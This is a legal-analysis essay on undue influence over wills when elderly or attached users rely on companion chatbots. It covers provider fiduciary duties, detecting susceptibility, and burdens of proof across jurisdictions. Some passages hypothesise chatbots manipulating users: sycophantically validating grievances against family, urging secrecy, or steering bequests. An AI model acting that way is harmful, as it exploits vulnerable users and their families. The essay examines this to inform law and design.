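These facts describe how someone uses a chatbot, and Huntington argues that the law should also consider how the person feels about it. In psychology, "attachment" is the drive to form a close bond with someone and depend on them for security. In Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy even when a wire one supplied the milk. Huntington argues that people can likewise become attached to something that does not care for them, and that attachment makes them easier to hurt or exploit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that all four established markers of attachment, including a lasting wish to stay close, appear in the use of AI companions. Unlike most other objects of attachment, AI companions also prompt people to look after them.

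Family law already intervenes in close relationships when a power imbalance makes harm likely, as with child abuse, partner violence and elder abuse. Clare Huntington wants lawmakers to apply the same reasoning to companion chatbots, though she does not propose treating a chatbot as a spouse or giving users a family-law claim. She acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Family law mostly leaves friendships alone, and in Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington '96 on AI Companions* she says it gives adults wide latitude to consent to all kinds of relationships. Her case is therefore stronger for a 13-year-old than for a clear-headed 80-year-old.

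In an undue influence case, attachment could help either side. It makes trust more believable, but affection is also the usual innocent explanation for generosity. The law does not presume influence between spouses, partly because it is not strange for a wife to give her husband a large benefit out of love.

That explanation works less well for a chatbot. *Digital Companionship* found that some Replika users felt morally responsible for their companions, whether or not they believed the companions had human abilities. If one of these users left money to keep a companion running, the money would go to the provider, for which the user may have no affection. Huntington similarly says that such users are really in a relationship with a technology company.

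### Providers as fiduciaries

If the relationship is really with a company, the company could owe the user a fiduciary's duties. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces this idea to Ian Kerr, who suggested in a Canadian law journal in 2001 that some online services already had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship with their users. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain later proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Academics debated the proposal for years, but it never took hold in law.

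Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that the attempt to treat platforms as fiduciaries failed because they lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required. Platforms had no defined purpose, users did not delegate anything meaningful to them, and users did not make themselves vulnerable by trusting them. Someone who scrolls through a feed, for example, has not asked the platform to look after anything. Marks thinks AI systems are different because companies market them as advisers, therapists and companions, and so cultivate all three.

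Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. What the system says could therefore help create the duty, even if the company never advertised it as an adviser. The duty would fall on the deployer, the company that puts the system in front of the user, and cover only what the system undertook to do, so the deployer of a "doctor bot" would not owe all the duties of a doctor. Within that scope, the duty of loyalty would rule out kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, the duty of care would require competence suited to the task, and the duty of confidentiality would restrict what the company did with the user's secrets. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes making a similar standard a design principle.

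The argument is persuasive for a companion sold as a confidant or a tool sold for planning care. It is weaker for a general assistant, whose purpose is no more defined than a social network's. Marks allows for this by placing systems on a spectrum, from those marketed for a fiduciary's role to those that users see as authoritative even though the systems never claimed to be.

Marks thinks courts can start now, without legislation. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) also want a duty of loyalty but doubt that American common law will supply it. They reason that agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, requires the user to control the agent directly, so Congress would have to create the duty. This does not refute Marks's argument, because other fiduciaries, such as guardians, are not controlled by the people they protect. Their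 proposal is also narrower, covering only systems that act for a user with delegated authority, so it would exclude a companion chatbot that only talks.

Some judges would resist Marks more directly. In a 2025 Supreme Court of Texas case, one opinion called the "informal" fiduciary relationship "a fiction we should no longer entertain" and would confine fiduciary duties to roles Texas law already recognises.

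A challenger under section 8.3 does not have to prove a fiduciary relationship, since a reliant one is enough. Fiduciary status matters more for the provider's duties while the user is alive, when a loyal system could still refer them to a human adviser.

### Objections

A chatbot is not a legal person and has no assets with which to pay a judgment, so Genasci Smith and colleagues place the duty on companies. The lack of legal personhood is still a problem for undue influence, because Lord Nicholls described influence that one person gains over another. A court would have to treat trust in the chatbot as trust in the company behind it, which raises separate questions about who is acting when a chatbot replies.

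Providers can also point to terms of service in which they tell users not to rely on the system. Marks would not let a company encourage trust and then disclaim responsibility in boilerplate. Even if the terms stand, they may show only that a user was not justified in expecting loyalty. Comment g also covers a user who was in fact accustomed to being guided, and the terms cannot disprove that. Writers at the Uehiro Oxford Institute doubt that even a visible warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" overcomes the habit of treating chatbots as human.

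People can trust a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, which weakens the related defence that users know what they are talking to. New York has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines since November 2025, and California followed in January 2026. Disclosure prevents one kind of deception, but in an experiment by Sandra Matz, described in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, people who knew that AI had written a message found it just as persuasive as people who thought a human had. Most of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* knew they were talking to a machine and still reported bonds as strong as those with people, or stronger.

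None of this proves that disclosure has no effect on attachment. Matz tested persuasive messages, not long relationships, and users who describe a strong bond cannot tell us how strong it would have been without the label. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports a warning that repeated reminders could distress people who are already isolated. However, the warning comes from an opinion paper by two researchers who are also calling for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). Still, a provider that relied on a label to disprove trust would have little evidence to support its argument.

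The hardest objection is that, while a lawyer can be loyal to fifty clients, a duty of loyalty owed to hundreds of millions of users may mean little in practice. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual remedies for disloyal agents, including monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that users cannot see most breaches and would usually lose too little to make suing worthwhile.

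End-of-life decisions are a partial exception to that last point. A disputed will may involve a house, so disappointed relatives have good reason to investigate, but they may still not find out that the chatbot was involved.

*Etridge* suggests how to deal with scale. Banks lend to so many couples that the judges did not expect them to investigate every marriage. They set minimum requirements for banks to meet before taking a wife's guarantee, which Lord Bingham wanted to be "clear, simple and practically operable". He accepted that these would reduce the risk that a husband had coerced his wife to an acceptable level, but not eliminate it. A provider could follow a similar routine when a conversation turns to a will, such as suggesting a human adviser, without first working out how much each user trusts it.

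## Judging who is susceptible

The routine that *Etridge* suggests would treat every user alike, but people differ greatly in how much pressure they can withstand. Courts account for this by considering susceptibility, which means that a person's age, illness, isolation, dependence or grief makes pressure more likely to succeed. In England and Wales, how much pressure amounts to coercion depends partly on how strong the testator is, physically and mentally. The court applied this rule in *Edwards v Edwards and others*, the 2007 case of the son who lied about his brother, and the judge in *Wingrove v Wingrove* had already said the same of people close to death.

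*Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues, 2021) is advice for expert witnesses from two Canadian psychiatrists and two estate lawyers. They write that modest influence may be undue if the testator is cognitively impaired, depressed and isolated, but that a healthy testator would have to face considerable pressure before it counted as undue.

### Capable but susceptible

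A person can have the capacity to make a will and still be highly susceptible. Law Journals' *Schrader v Schrader* summarizes a 2013 English case in which a mother knew her grandchildren and most of their addresses, listed her belongings and altered a draft of her will. The judge found that she had capacity and knew what the will said. But she depended on her son Nick, who had a forceful personality and thought his parents had treated him and his brother unequally. The judge inferred from these and other facts that Nick had unduly influenced her.

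Karim v Steele, another English case, concerned a will that a woman named Sheila made in 2015, at 85. Blake Morgan's *A will unravelled* recounts that her hospital notes mentioned a dementia diagnosis and that she got an old friend's name wrong when giving instructions for the will. The court still found that she had capacity. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that the court set the will aside because a Mr Quinn had exploited her vulnerabilities and used false allegations to turn her against Ms Karim, the main beneficiary of her previous will.

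Susceptibility alone does not invalidate a will. Kantaben Patel made her last will in July 2020, the year she learned that she had terminal cancer, and died that December. Her daughter argued that illness had left Patel vulnerable and that relatives had pressured her, but the High Court upheld the will, according to Machins' *High Court Upholds Will Challenge Defence*.

Pennsylvania law recognises a condition between health and incapacity called "weakened intellect", which means persistent confusion, disorientation and forgetfulness. Panzer explains that a challenger there must show both weakened intellect and a confidential relationship to shift the burden of proof. New Jersey and Florida do not require weakened intellect. Panzer testified about a Mr A, whose dementia met Pennsylvania's test for weakened intellect, although he might have been able to make a valid will during lucid intervals.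 His neurologist had described only mild impairment, but Panzer found evidence of more serious impairment in the notes of speech and occupational therapists, who had seen how he coped with ordinary tasks.

### What clinicians and social workers record

A task force of the International Psychogeriatric Association, an organisation of specialists in older people's mental health, listed warning signs of undue influence in *The wills of older people* (2008). The social signs are dependency, isolation, family conflict and recent bereavement. The psychological and physical signs include disability, a deathbed will, substance abuse, sexual bargaining, personality disorders, and mental disorders such as dementia, delirium, depression and paranoia. The legal signs are that the will's terms are unnatural or depart from the testator's earlier wishes, or that a beneficiary arranged it.

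Herrmann and colleagues explain how such conditions help an influencer. Someone with a poor memory may believe they have already agreed to a change, or that a daughter who visits often never comes. Impaired judgement makes it harder to tell whether a person is sincere. Depression often accompanies early dementia, before anyone has noticed the cognitive changes, and makes attention and promises of care very powerful. People with early dementia may also become suspicious of those closest to them, which an influencer can exploit. Physical dependence can make even a clear-minded person susceptible, because the threat of a nursing home frightens people who cannot manage alone.

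Grief was important in the 2013 English case *Schomberg & ors v Taylor & ors*, reported by Law Journals. After a woman's husband died, a relative persistently pressed her to make a new will while she was physically and mentally fragile. Nobody disputed her capacity, but the court upheld her previous will instead of the new one.

Medication and haste add to the risk close to death. Panzer lists drug effects, dehydration and infection among the causes of delirium, a state of acute confusion. Peisah, Luxenberg and colleagues write in *Deathbed wills* that delirium is very common in terminally ill patients and that clinicians often miss it. A patient with the quiet form can simply look tired.

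Staff at California's Adult Protective Services, who investigate suspected abuse of vulnerable adults, can record signs of undue influence on the *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016). They tick each item that applies and add examples. Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed the form from existing research, focus groups with 33 providers of these services, a pilot with 15 staff, and interviews with experts.

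| Part of the form | What the worker records |
|---|---|
| Client's vulnerability | Poor health or disability; dependence on others for care; problems with hearing, sight or speech; problems with memory; difficulty communicating and understanding; not understanding the consequences of decisions; developmental disability; passive behaviour; distress such as grief or depression; language or literacy barriers; isolation; a chaotic home; whether the influencer knew or should have known of the vulnerability |
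| Influencer's power | A position of trust as a relative, carer, professional or holder of legal authority; control of the client's money; a role as immigration sponsor, landlord, care home operator or predatory salesperson; access to the client's home, finances, documents or private information |
| Tactics | Controlling food, sleep, medication or care; promising riches; making false claims, including of expertise; as a professional or paid carer, involving the client in one's private life or asking for gifts or loans; controlling information; cutting off visitors, phone or post; instilling distrust and fear; moving in, or moving the client; replacing the client's usual doctor, lawyer or bank; making repeated self-serving requests; applying pressure during distress or illness; using affection, sex or intimidation; rushing secret decisions; encouraging gifts or bequests |
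| Unfair outcomes | Financial loss; changes to earlier plans, such as new beneficiaries; gifts out of proportion to the relationship; loss of the home; deterioration of the home; loss of control over accounts or property; identity theft; unexplained physical decline; depression or loss of the will to live; violation of rights, such as the right to refuse treatment |

The form has no score or cut-off. Depending on the case, the worker may then arrange a capacity assessment, interview relatives or contact the client's bank.

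A 2021 review by Herrmann and colleagues found no study of the validity or reliability of this form or any other formal tool for assessing undue influence. No one knows which warning signs are necessary or sufficient, and many are very common. The characteristics that the review collected from the literature include being over 75, female, widowed and living alone, which describes many women whom nobody is pressuring.

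Experts also disagree about how to use the signs. The task force suggested that undue influence becomes more likely as the number of red flags increases. Herrmann and colleagues think a medical witness should concentrate on the testator's condition and leave the rest to the court.

### What a chatbot could know

A social worker fills in the form after meeting the client, often at home. A chatbot has only the user's words and the times and lengths of their conversations. If a woman asks the same question about her will three times in a week, she may have forgotten the answer or be checking it. Her son could be standing behind her or typing for her. Many users with dementia could not disclose it even if asked, because they don't know they have it. About 11% of older Americans have dementia, and more than half of them have no diagnosis, according to *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies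 in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*.

Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, tested whether AI could detect decline from text. A chatbot interviewed 153 Americans aged 55 or over, who had already said whether they believed they were experiencing cognitive decline. It asked about their work, friends and memories, and about problems such as getting lost in familiar places. The researchers held back 31 people for the final test. The best language model matched 23 of their self-assessments (74%), but a program that always answered "no decline" would have matched 20. A model that used questionnaires, a cognitive task and personality measures matched 27. The interviews barely predicted scores on the one objective test, which measured mental speed. An ordinary chat about recipes or grandchildren would probably reveal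 even less.

Other results range from poor to almost perfect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test of three older chatbots on transcripts of people describing a picture. The chatbots were right between 38% and 54% of the time, and one of them, Google's Bard, labelled about six in ten healthy speakers as having Alzheimer's disease. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* cites a system that detected impairment in free conversation with 98% accuracy. That system used a classifier trained for the task, and a language model used alone was only 57% to 61% accurate. Newer models may well do better. But these researchers were looking for cognitive decline, and none measured whether a person would give in to pressure.

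Providers have more experience detecting acute distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300. "Severe" meant something like an acute crisis, so it probably would not include a composed widow talking about her will. The grading was also rough, since validation showed only that over 95% of Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

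### Why most flags would be wrong

If few users are susceptible, even a good detector would mostly flag people who aren't. Suppose 2% of users are highly susceptible, and a detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly doesn't flag 95% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 1,000 users, it would flag about 18 who are highly susceptible and 49 who are not.

Among 10,000 users, 200 are highly susceptible. The detector flags 180 of them and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. The share of flagged people who are truly susceptible is therefore

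180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27%.

OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its own detection to screening for a rare disease, in which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The real detectors of cognitive impairment with available figures look weaker than the invented one. *DiAbot* cites a chatbot with 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity for early dementia, and *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques for Early Detection* lists a system for stroke survivors with 75% sensitivity and 73% specificity. If 2% of users were susceptible to undue influence, only about 13% of the people flagged by a susceptibility detector as accurate as the first would be susceptible, and about 5% for one as accurate as the second. The invented detector would need a specificity of just over 98% for half of its flags to be correct.

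A flag is more likely to be right when more of the users are susceptible. In a hospice where 20% of users were highly susceptible (another invented figure), the same detector would be right about 82% of the people it flagged. Detection is therefore easier to justify for a hospital's care-planning tool than for a general assistant. The 490 people lose very little if the chatbot merely suggests talking to a solicitor, but they lose the help they came for if it refuses to discuss wills.

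### Vulnerability that develops in use

Someone who is not susceptible when they start using a chatbot may become so through their conversations with it. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, call these "emergent vulnerabilities" and argue that laws built on stable categories of vulnerable people cannot fully anticipate them. A healthy woman of 60 with a busy social life might fit no such category when she downloads a companion app, yet consult it about every decision a year later. Panzer similarly describes undue influence between humans as a relationship in which power shifts over time.

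The evidence that chatbots cause this is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI and MIT researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have used it more. The five-day study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, in which some users became less comfortable seeking human advice, is slightly better evidence of causation because it followed the same people over time.

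Sharma and colleagues found that conversations had more potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions when users were more vulnerable or more attached to the chatbot. When beliefs were at risk, the model most often validated what users already thought, and the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. The widow's conversations about her sons fit this pattern closely. But the researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they could not see whether users became more vulnerable over months.

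A provider that stores conversations could look for changes such as a gradual shift in how a user talks about her children. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. These notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a shift like that would not trigger one.

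### Detection or equal protection

To find the 2%, a provider would have to search everyone's conversations for signs of illness. It would then hold health information that users never meant to give, and that relatives might later want for a court case. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) shows how a provider can limit the intrusion. An adult chooses someone whom OpenAI may alert about a serious risk of self-harm. Automated monitoring flags the conversation, trained staff review it, and the alert contains no transcript. This design could backfire for wills, because the trusted contact may be the relative applying the pressure.

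Detection can also lead a provider to treat old people as incapable. Foot Anstey's *How much evidence do you need to support an undue influence challenge* reminds charities that, in England and Wales, a dementia diagnosis is not enough to prove that a testator lacked capacity. A chatbot that stopped helping because it suspected dementia would be stricter than a court. Refusal would also do most harm to people isolated by age, illness or disability, who would find it hardest to get help from a lawyer or anyone else. The Law Commission thinks these people are also most at risk of financial abuse, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Could undue influence claims have more chance of success*.

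Detecting vulnerability also creates a legal risk for the provider. Like the screening form, California's statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, makes it relevant whether the influencer "knew or should have known" of the vulnerability. A stored flag would be evidence that the provider knew. Its lawyers might therefore prefer that it not check for vulnerability, but that is risky because the statute also covers what the provider should have known.

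The alternative is to give everyone the same protection whenever the subject is a will or life-sustaining treatment. A system can recognise these subjects from the user's words much more easily than it can infer memory loss or loneliness, and it doesn't have to judge anyone's health. This also protects people with undiagnosed dementia. Banks likewise apply the *Etridge* routine according to the type of transaction.

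The provider cannot tell who is frail, so it should design its protections for people who are easily influenced. Users who are harder to influence would lose little by reading a balanced account of the options or a suggestion to consult someone independent. The chatbot should still answer the question, because some users have no other source of advice. If a user volunteers that she has dementia, or that her nephew is typing for her, the chatbot can take more care without having searched for signs of either.

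Equal protection seems the better default for a general assistant, but it may come too late for the widow. By the time she mentions her will, the chatbot has been agreeing with her about her sons for weeks. To help her, a provider would have to make the chatbot less sycophantic in ordinary conversations about family.

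## Suspicious circumstances and the burden of proof

Suppose the widow dies and her sons challenge her will. Nobody else was present when she talked to the chatbot, and she can no longer describe what happened. People challenging wills had this difficulty long before chatbots. Oregon State Bar's *Undue influence cases* (2025) quotes an old New York judgment about the Parish will, in which the court thought direct evidence against the principal beneficiary "could hardly be expected" because she had so many easy ways to hide her influence.

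Courts therefore let challengers rely on suspicious circumstances, which are facts about how a document was made, or about its terms, that the people defending it need to explain. In some places these facts also shift the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove a fact. Whoever holds that burden loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

### From suspicion to presumption

In American law, the person challenging a will normally has the initial burden of proof. In *Gestner*, the Idaho Supreme Court listed four things the challenger must prove: the testator was open to influence, someone had an opportunity to exert it, that person was disposed to exert it, and the result looks like the product of undue influence.

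The presumption in comment f of the Restatement gives the challenger a shorter route to proving undue influence. Once the challenger has proved a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances, the court concludes that there was undue influence unless the proponent, the party asking it to uphold the will, rebuts the presumption. Idaho widened the range of relationships that can trigger the presumption when it adopted this comment, according to the American Law Institute's *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024).

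Under comment f, the proponent then only has to produce some evidence that the testator acted freely, such as testimony from the lawyer who took the instructions. The presumption no longer applies after that, and the challenger still has to persuade the court. Most states go further and make the proponent persuade the court that there was no undue influence, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*. Lawyers can easily get this wrong in front of a jury, and Stare Decisis' *Issues in Trust & Estate Litigation* (2018) describes a Nebraska appeal about the proper jury instructions.

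In *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, Spivack (2010) recounts a Pennsylvania case that shows the steps in order. Rose Lakatosh was elderly and estranged from most of her family when Roger Jacobs befriended her. He visited at least once a day and suggested that she give him power of attorney, which she did. She then made a will, drafted by a lawyer who was Jacobs's second cousin, that left Jacobs all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. The power of attorney helped to establish the confidential relationship, and a tape recording of the signing showed that she had a weakened intellect, which Pennsylvania also requires. Together with the size of the gift, these facts shifted the burden of proof to Jacobs, and he could not meet it.

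A proponent who offers nothing to rebut the presumption will usually lose. Not testifying is risky even for a proponent who has other evidence. In *Will of Kaufmann*, a 1964 New York case published on Justia, the proponent was Walter Weiss, whom the testator had once hired as a financial adviser for $10,000 a year. Weiss lost after two trials, and he did not testify at either.

District of Columbia law is much less favourable to challengers. *In re Loraine Boley Ingersoll Trust* (Reid, 2008) concerned an 88-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer who signed changes to her trust in hospital, days after heart surgery. Hospital staff recorded that afternoon that she was alert and oriented. Her son William had arranged the signing and dealt with the lawyers, one of whom had never met or spoken to her about an earlier version. The trust put a quarter of her estate into a family foundation, and the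 trial judge found that it gave William sole control over this money. The judge struck out the foundation, partly because William and an associate had sat on her hospital bed. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that a confidential relationship alone raises no presumption of undue influence, that suspicion is not enough, and that the evidence of coercion must be clear and convincing.

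### Eight factors and their AI counterparts

Comment h of the Restatement lists eight factors for deciding whether circumstances are suspicious. None is decisive, and a court can consider others. For each factor, the table gives a possible counterpart in a case about a chatbot and the weakness a proponent would point to.

| Restatement factor | Counterpart with a chatbot | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
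| The testator's weakened condition | The user discusses the will while sedated, confused or newly bereaved | Text reveals little about health |
| The alleged wrongdoer's part in preparing or procuring the will | The chatbot proposes a beneficiary, writes the clauses or recommends a will-writing service | Users ask for drafting help for ordinary reasons |
| Whether the testator had independent advice | The chatbot answers every legal question and the user consults nobody else | Many people who write their own wills take no advice |
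| Secrecy or haste | The chatbot suggests keeping the will from the family, or takes the user from first idea to final text in one evening | Most people chat in private, and speed is part of the appeal |
| A change in the testator's attitude to others because of the relationship | The user's opinion of her children worsens over months of agreeable replies | The children may have earned it |
| A marked difference from earlier wills | A new will reverses the old one soon after the conversations begin | Deaths, quarrels and new friendships also change wills |
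| A settled purpose that runs through earlier wills | Wills from before the user had the chatbot favour the same people | This factor usually helps the proponent |
| A result that a reasonable person would call unnatural, unjust or unfair | The will benefits the provider, or cuts out a devoted child for no apparent reason | Judges may mistake the unusual for the unfair |

Ordinary use of AI satisfies several of these factors at once. If a man writes his will with a general AI assistant in one night, sees no lawyer and tells nobody, relatives who contest the will can cite haste, secrecy, a lack of advice and the assistant's participation. A court that counted factors would find the will suspicious, although the assistant may only have put his own wishes into legal language. The court would learn more by asking who first proposed each gift.

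The second factor is much stronger if the participant also inherits. Washington State's leading case, as quoted in vLex's *Chapter C. Undue Influence*, lists three facts as the most important: the beneficiary had a fiduciary or confidential relationship with the testator, took an active part in preparing or procuring the will, and received an unusually large share. Neither the widow's chatbot nor its provider inherits anything, so that list would help her sons little. Comment f would help them more, because it refers to an "alleged wrongdoer", who does not have to benefit.

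Secrecy counts for less when it was the testator's own choice. In a New Mexico case, the trial judge found it suspicious that Mr Gersbach had been secretive and had left the same property differently in an earlier will. Justice Minzner, writing for the state's Supreme Court, considered the evidence too weak to support a presumption. A chatbot user's decision to hide her plans from her children would likewise count for less, unless the chatbot had encouraged it.

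An earlier will can settle the matter in the proponent's favour. In *Smith v. Surratt*, an Oregon case from 1968, relatives raised suspicions about Dr Peery's 1965 will, but he had shown the same intentions in a will made a year earlier. If the widow had already favoured the same neighbours in a will made before she bought her first smartphone, her sons' case would probably fail, and nobody would need the provider's records to see why.

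Good notes from an independent adviser are nearly as useful. Marjorie's lawyer in *Gestner* filled in a four-page worksheet on her capacity. He wrote on it that undue influence was "something to look out for" and recorded her answer. Marjorie later signed a note, typed by Julie's daughter, which claimed that most of her money had been spent on her care, though the trust still held over $450,000 when she died. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld the change to the trust despite this note, and recommended such worksheets to other lawyers. A lawyer could easily add a question about whether the client has discussed the will with an AI, and what it suggested.

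### England and Wales: suspicion about understanding

English law does not presume undue influence over a will, so challengers must prove it as a question of fact, according to the judge's summary of the law in the 2007 *Edwards* case, which Pearce reproduces. Motive and opportunity are relevant but not enough, even if the influencer did cause the testator to prefer them to someone else. Sloan writes that, after *Rea*, a challenger can still succeed without direct evidence, but only if undue influence is "more probable than any other hypothesis".

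The English doctrine of suspicion concerns whether the person making a will knew and approved of its contents. In *Barry v Butlin* (1838), the Privy Council held that a court should be suspicious when the person who prepares a will benefits from it, and should refuse to uphold the will unless the suspicion is removed. In *Wintle v Nye* (1959), a solicitor had drawn up a complicated will for an elderly client, Kitty Wells, and stood to receive most of her estate. A jury found for the solicitor, but her cousin, Colonel Wintle, won his appeal to the House of Lords because the trial judge had not made the jury understand how heavy the solicitor's burden was. The Lords explained that suspicion may be slight and easy to dispel, or so grave that hardly anything could remove it.

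Removing the suspicion means proving that the testator understood and approved the contents. The widow's beneficiaries could do this easily, since she explained her reasons to a solicitor. The doctrine could apply to a drafting tool that inserted a gift to its own provider. Suspicion can also arise where the drafter gains nothing, although *Barry* and *Wintle* concern drafters who benefited. The doctrine might be most useful where the problem is a lack of understanding rather than persuasion, such as when a man asks a chatbot to "be fair to everyone" and signs twelve pages about trusts that he cannot follow.

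### Canada: one province reverses the burden

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the common-law approach in *Vout v Hay* (1995), where it upheld the will of an 81-year-old farmer who left most of his estate to a 29-year-old friend. If a testator signed with the proper formalities after reading the will or hearing it read, and seemed to understand it, the court presumes that the testator knew and approved its contents and had the capacity to make it. If suspicious circumstances cast doubt on knowledge and approval or on capacity, the will's proponent must prove whichever is in doubt. The burden of proving undue influence stays with the challenger.

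Alexi's *When will a court consider suspicious circumstances in a Will?* lists six factors that a New Brunswick court later drew from *Vout*. They are close to the Restatement's and include whether the will "seems to make testamentary sense". Their effect is different in Canada, though, because suspicion raises the question of what the testator understood but does not change who must prove pressure.

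British Columbia changed this by statute. Under section 52 of its Wills, Estates and Succession Act, a challenger need only show that someone was in a position where there was potential for dependence or domination. The proponent must then prove that this person did not exercise undue influence. Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* contrasts this with Ontario, where challengers still carry the burden, and raises the question of whether Ontario should change its law too.

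Section 52 does not require suspicious circumstances, and "potential" is a low threshold. A housebound man who has consulted a companion chatbot about everything for a year might meet it, if a court accepted that the "person" in the statute could be the company behind the chatbot. The proponent's best answer would probably be to show that the man had an independent adviser. Disinherited.com's *Undue Influence: Presumption Rebutted* explains that, for lifetime gifts, judges in the province also consider whether the donor understood what they were doing and could resist influence. In the case it discusses, an independent witness remembered the donor saying he was proud to have helped buy the property.

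### California: presumptions against drafters and carers

California defines undue influence in section 15610.70 of its Welfare and Institutions Code as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider the same four factors as the social workers' screening form: the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result. A chatbot could use many of those tactics, but its persuasion would still have to overcome the person's free will, and an unfair result alone is not enough to prove undue influence.

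Section 21380 of the Probate Code is stricter and more mechanical. It presumes fraud or undue influence when a will or similar document gives something to certain people, such as:

- the person who drafted the document
- a fiduciary of the testator who transcribed it or had it transcribed
- a paid carer of a dependent adult, if the adult signed during the period of care or within 90 days before or after it

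The presumption also covers close relatives and some business associates of these people. A carer can rebut it with clear and convincing evidence, but a drafter cannot rebut it. A carer who tries and fails must pay the other side's costs. There are exceptions for the testator's own relatives, small gifts and gifts to charities.

The code's definition of care services includes companionship, if someone provides it because of the adult's dependent condition. That could describe a companion chatbot supplied to a woman who cannot leave her flat. If she left money to the provider, her family could argue that the provider was a carer or, if the chatbot wrote the will, its drafter. They could not argue this if the chatbot persuaded her to favour a neighbour, because the section applies only to gifts to the listed people and those connected with them. For the same reason, the section would not cover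 gifts to a particular charity that a chatbot steered users towards.

A gift can avoid the presumption of undue influence through independent review. Under section 21384, a lawyer with no interest in the gift counsels the testator about its consequences, away from heirs and beneficiaries, tries to determine whether fraud or undue influence caused it, and signs a certificate. This model is practical for AI because the lawyer does not need to know how the system works. It protects people who have misunderstood the gift or who would admit in private that they feel under pressure. But the widow would easily get her certificate, because she sincerely wants to make the will.

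### The Law Commission's proposal

In May 2025 the Law Commission proposed moving England and Wales partway towards these systems because, according to the summary of its report *Modernising Wills Law*, courts with only circumstantial evidence tend to conclude that the persuasion was legitimate. Under clause 15 of its draft bill, a court may infer undue influence if the evidence provides reasonable grounds to suspect it, unless the proponent proves the contrary on the balance of probabilities. The court must consider the alleged influencer's conduct in relation to the will, any relationship of influence with the testator, and the circumstances in which the testator made the will.

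The word "may" gives judges a choice because the Commission wanted flexibility. Sloan hopes that this flexibility will outweigh the resulting uncertainty.

The bill also keeps Wilde's definition of coercion, as Hull & Hull point out, so it changes who has to explain but not what kind of influence counts. If the widow's sons raised a reasonable suspicion about the chatbot, her beneficiaries could answer with her solicitor's notes, which show that she was convinced. That answer will often be available when an AI works by convincing people. The Law Commission also wants to put the requirement of knowledge and approval into statute, because challengers have used it in place of undue influence when the testator fully understood the will.

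None of this is law yet. In October 2026 a House of Lords committee complained that the Ministry of Justice seemed to be doing nothing about the report. *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reports that the minister, Sarah Sackman, replied that work was "actively progressing" and that the government would publish its formal response as soon as possible. Her encouraging remarks mainly concerned electronic wills. Judges could also change the law before Parliament does. New Square Chambers' *Three Books Conference 2024* (2024), a barrister's paper written after *Rea*, mentions "judicial manoeuvre" as an alternative to legislation.

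### When a shifted burden changes the result

On the balance of probabilities, shifting the burden of proof from the challenger to the proponent changes the result only when the probability that undue influence produced the will, on all the evidence, is exactly 50%. A challenger who has the burden wins only if that probability is above 50%. If the proponent has the burden, the challenger also wins at exactly 50%.

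A higher standard of proof matters more. The table uses 75% to illustrate "clear and convincing" evidence, though courts do not attach a number to it.

| Law | What the challenger must prove first | Challenger then wins if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, and most of common-law Canada | Nothing separate | Above 50% |
| District of Columbia, as in *Ingersoll* | Nothing separate | At least 75% |
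| Restatement, comment f | A confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances | Above 50%, once the proponent has produced evidence |
| British Columbia, section 52 | A potential for dependence or domination | 50% or more |
| Law Commission's clause 15 | Reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence | 50% or more, if the court chooses to draw the inference |
| California, gift to a paid carer | That the carer's gift falls within section 21380 | Above 25% |

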